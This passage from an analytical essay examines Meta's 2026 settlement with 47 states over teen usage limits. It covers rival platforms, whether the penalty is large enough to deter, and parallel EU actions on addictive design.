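Georgia and AP both call the daily limit a "hard cap." A parent can lift it, but otherwise a teenager can't dismiss it as they could a reminder. The limit lasts five years, while most of the other obligations last ten.

These rules came from legal action rather than market pressure. Meta could have imposed all of them itself, and it agreed to them as a package only when it was on trial. It might eventually have adopted them anyway, since it was already adding protections for teenagers. But the settlement goes further than what Meta had done by August 2026 out of its own interest in keeping users.

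Meta's deal with 47 states also doesn't show that the new rules will make teenagers better off. A limit chosen by lawyers applies equally to someone learning to edit videos and someone who can't stop scrolling. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights organization, objected that the deal restricts all young people regardless of their needs and subjects every user to invasive age checks (States Newsroom's *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026)).

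An independent auditor will assess how Meta carries out the changes and how well they work, and the public will get summaries of the findings. But if every teenager gets the limits on the same day, the auditor will have no comparison group. Meta could solve this by introducing the limits in stages over a few weeks, as Google did when it cut the number of ads on phones.

### Bringing in the rivals

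Meta says the limits will work only if its rivals adopt them too. In an open letter to TikTok and YouTube, it wrote that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another" (Axios' *Meta agrees to $17 billion deal, pushing new industry standards* (2026)). Two video apps face the same problem when each would lose viewers by dropping an addictive feature alone, but far fewer if both dropped it.

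The settlement is designed to encourage the companies to adopt restrictions together. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable terms, the daily limit falls to one hour on each platform for ten years, and the night block expands to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta pays the remaining $5 billion only if TikTok and YouTube accept similar restrictions and make payments of their own. Reports disagree about whether each would pay about $5 billion or the two would split that amount. NPR described the arrangement as an apparent attempt to limit the competitive harm to Meta if the others refuse.

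Meta's claim about teenagers is plausible, but Meta has an obvious interest in seeing its competitors restricted. When Goodman and colleagues paid people to use Facebook less, far more of the freed time went to activities away from the phone than to Instagram and Snapchat. That experiment wasn't about teenagers, who may switch apps more readily. Still, it suggests that limits on Meta's apps could free some time for other things even if rivals don't adopt similar limits.

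### Is the penalty large enough?

The guaranteed $12.1 billion comes to about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford University, told NPR that the sum was "not exactly pocket change, but it's hardly a body blow." Meta's share price barely moved. Axios noted that investors had feared a much larger payout, so we can't infer from the share price what they thought the new limits would cost.

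A penalty that comes years later may not deter a company from making profits now. Suppose a feature would earn $1 billion a year, and that after five years a court might order the company to drop it and pay $12 billion. Discounted at 10% a year, the five years of income are worth $3.8 billion today and the penalty $7.5 billion. A company that cared only about money would therefore drop the feature only if it thought the chance of the penalty was above 51%.

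If the company could pay in ten annual installments starting in the fifth year, the penalty would be worth only $5.0 billion today, and the chance of a penalty would have to be above 75%. Both thresholds would be higher if the company also counted the feature's earnings after year five in cases with no penalty.

The timing in the example is close to that of the real case. The Wall Street Journal reported on Instagram's internal research in 2021, the states sued in 2023, and Meta settled in 2026. The payments also cover past conduct, so Meta owes them regardless of how it designs its next feature.

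The court's power to enforce the new rules could also influence that design, as could the prospect of further claims, because the deal leaves individuals and school districts free to sue. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported more than 3,000 personal injury claims and about 1,300 school district suits pending against Meta and other platforms. If juries awarded $6 million, as in Kaley's case, for each of 3,000 claims, the total would be $18 billion. But one verdict is not enough to predict how often juries would award such sums, and the appeals could still overturn that verdict.

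### Pressure from Europe

The European Union has addressed design more directly through its Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms responsible for the risks they create for users. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act, reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the law. One concern was that infinite scroll, which keeps supplying new videos, could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to fight them.

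In July the Commission issued a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, reported that Meta would have to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face a fine of up to $12 billion. A fine of that size would roughly equal the total Meta has guaranteed the American states over ten years.

The Commission's complaint resembles the model in which people move on to the next item on impulse after they have had enough. It targets the features that might cause this, whereas the American settlement mostly limits when and how long teenagers can use the apps. Europe is a second source of legal pressure over addictive design, but a preliminary finding changes nothing for users until a company changes its product, either by choice or because the Commission requires it.
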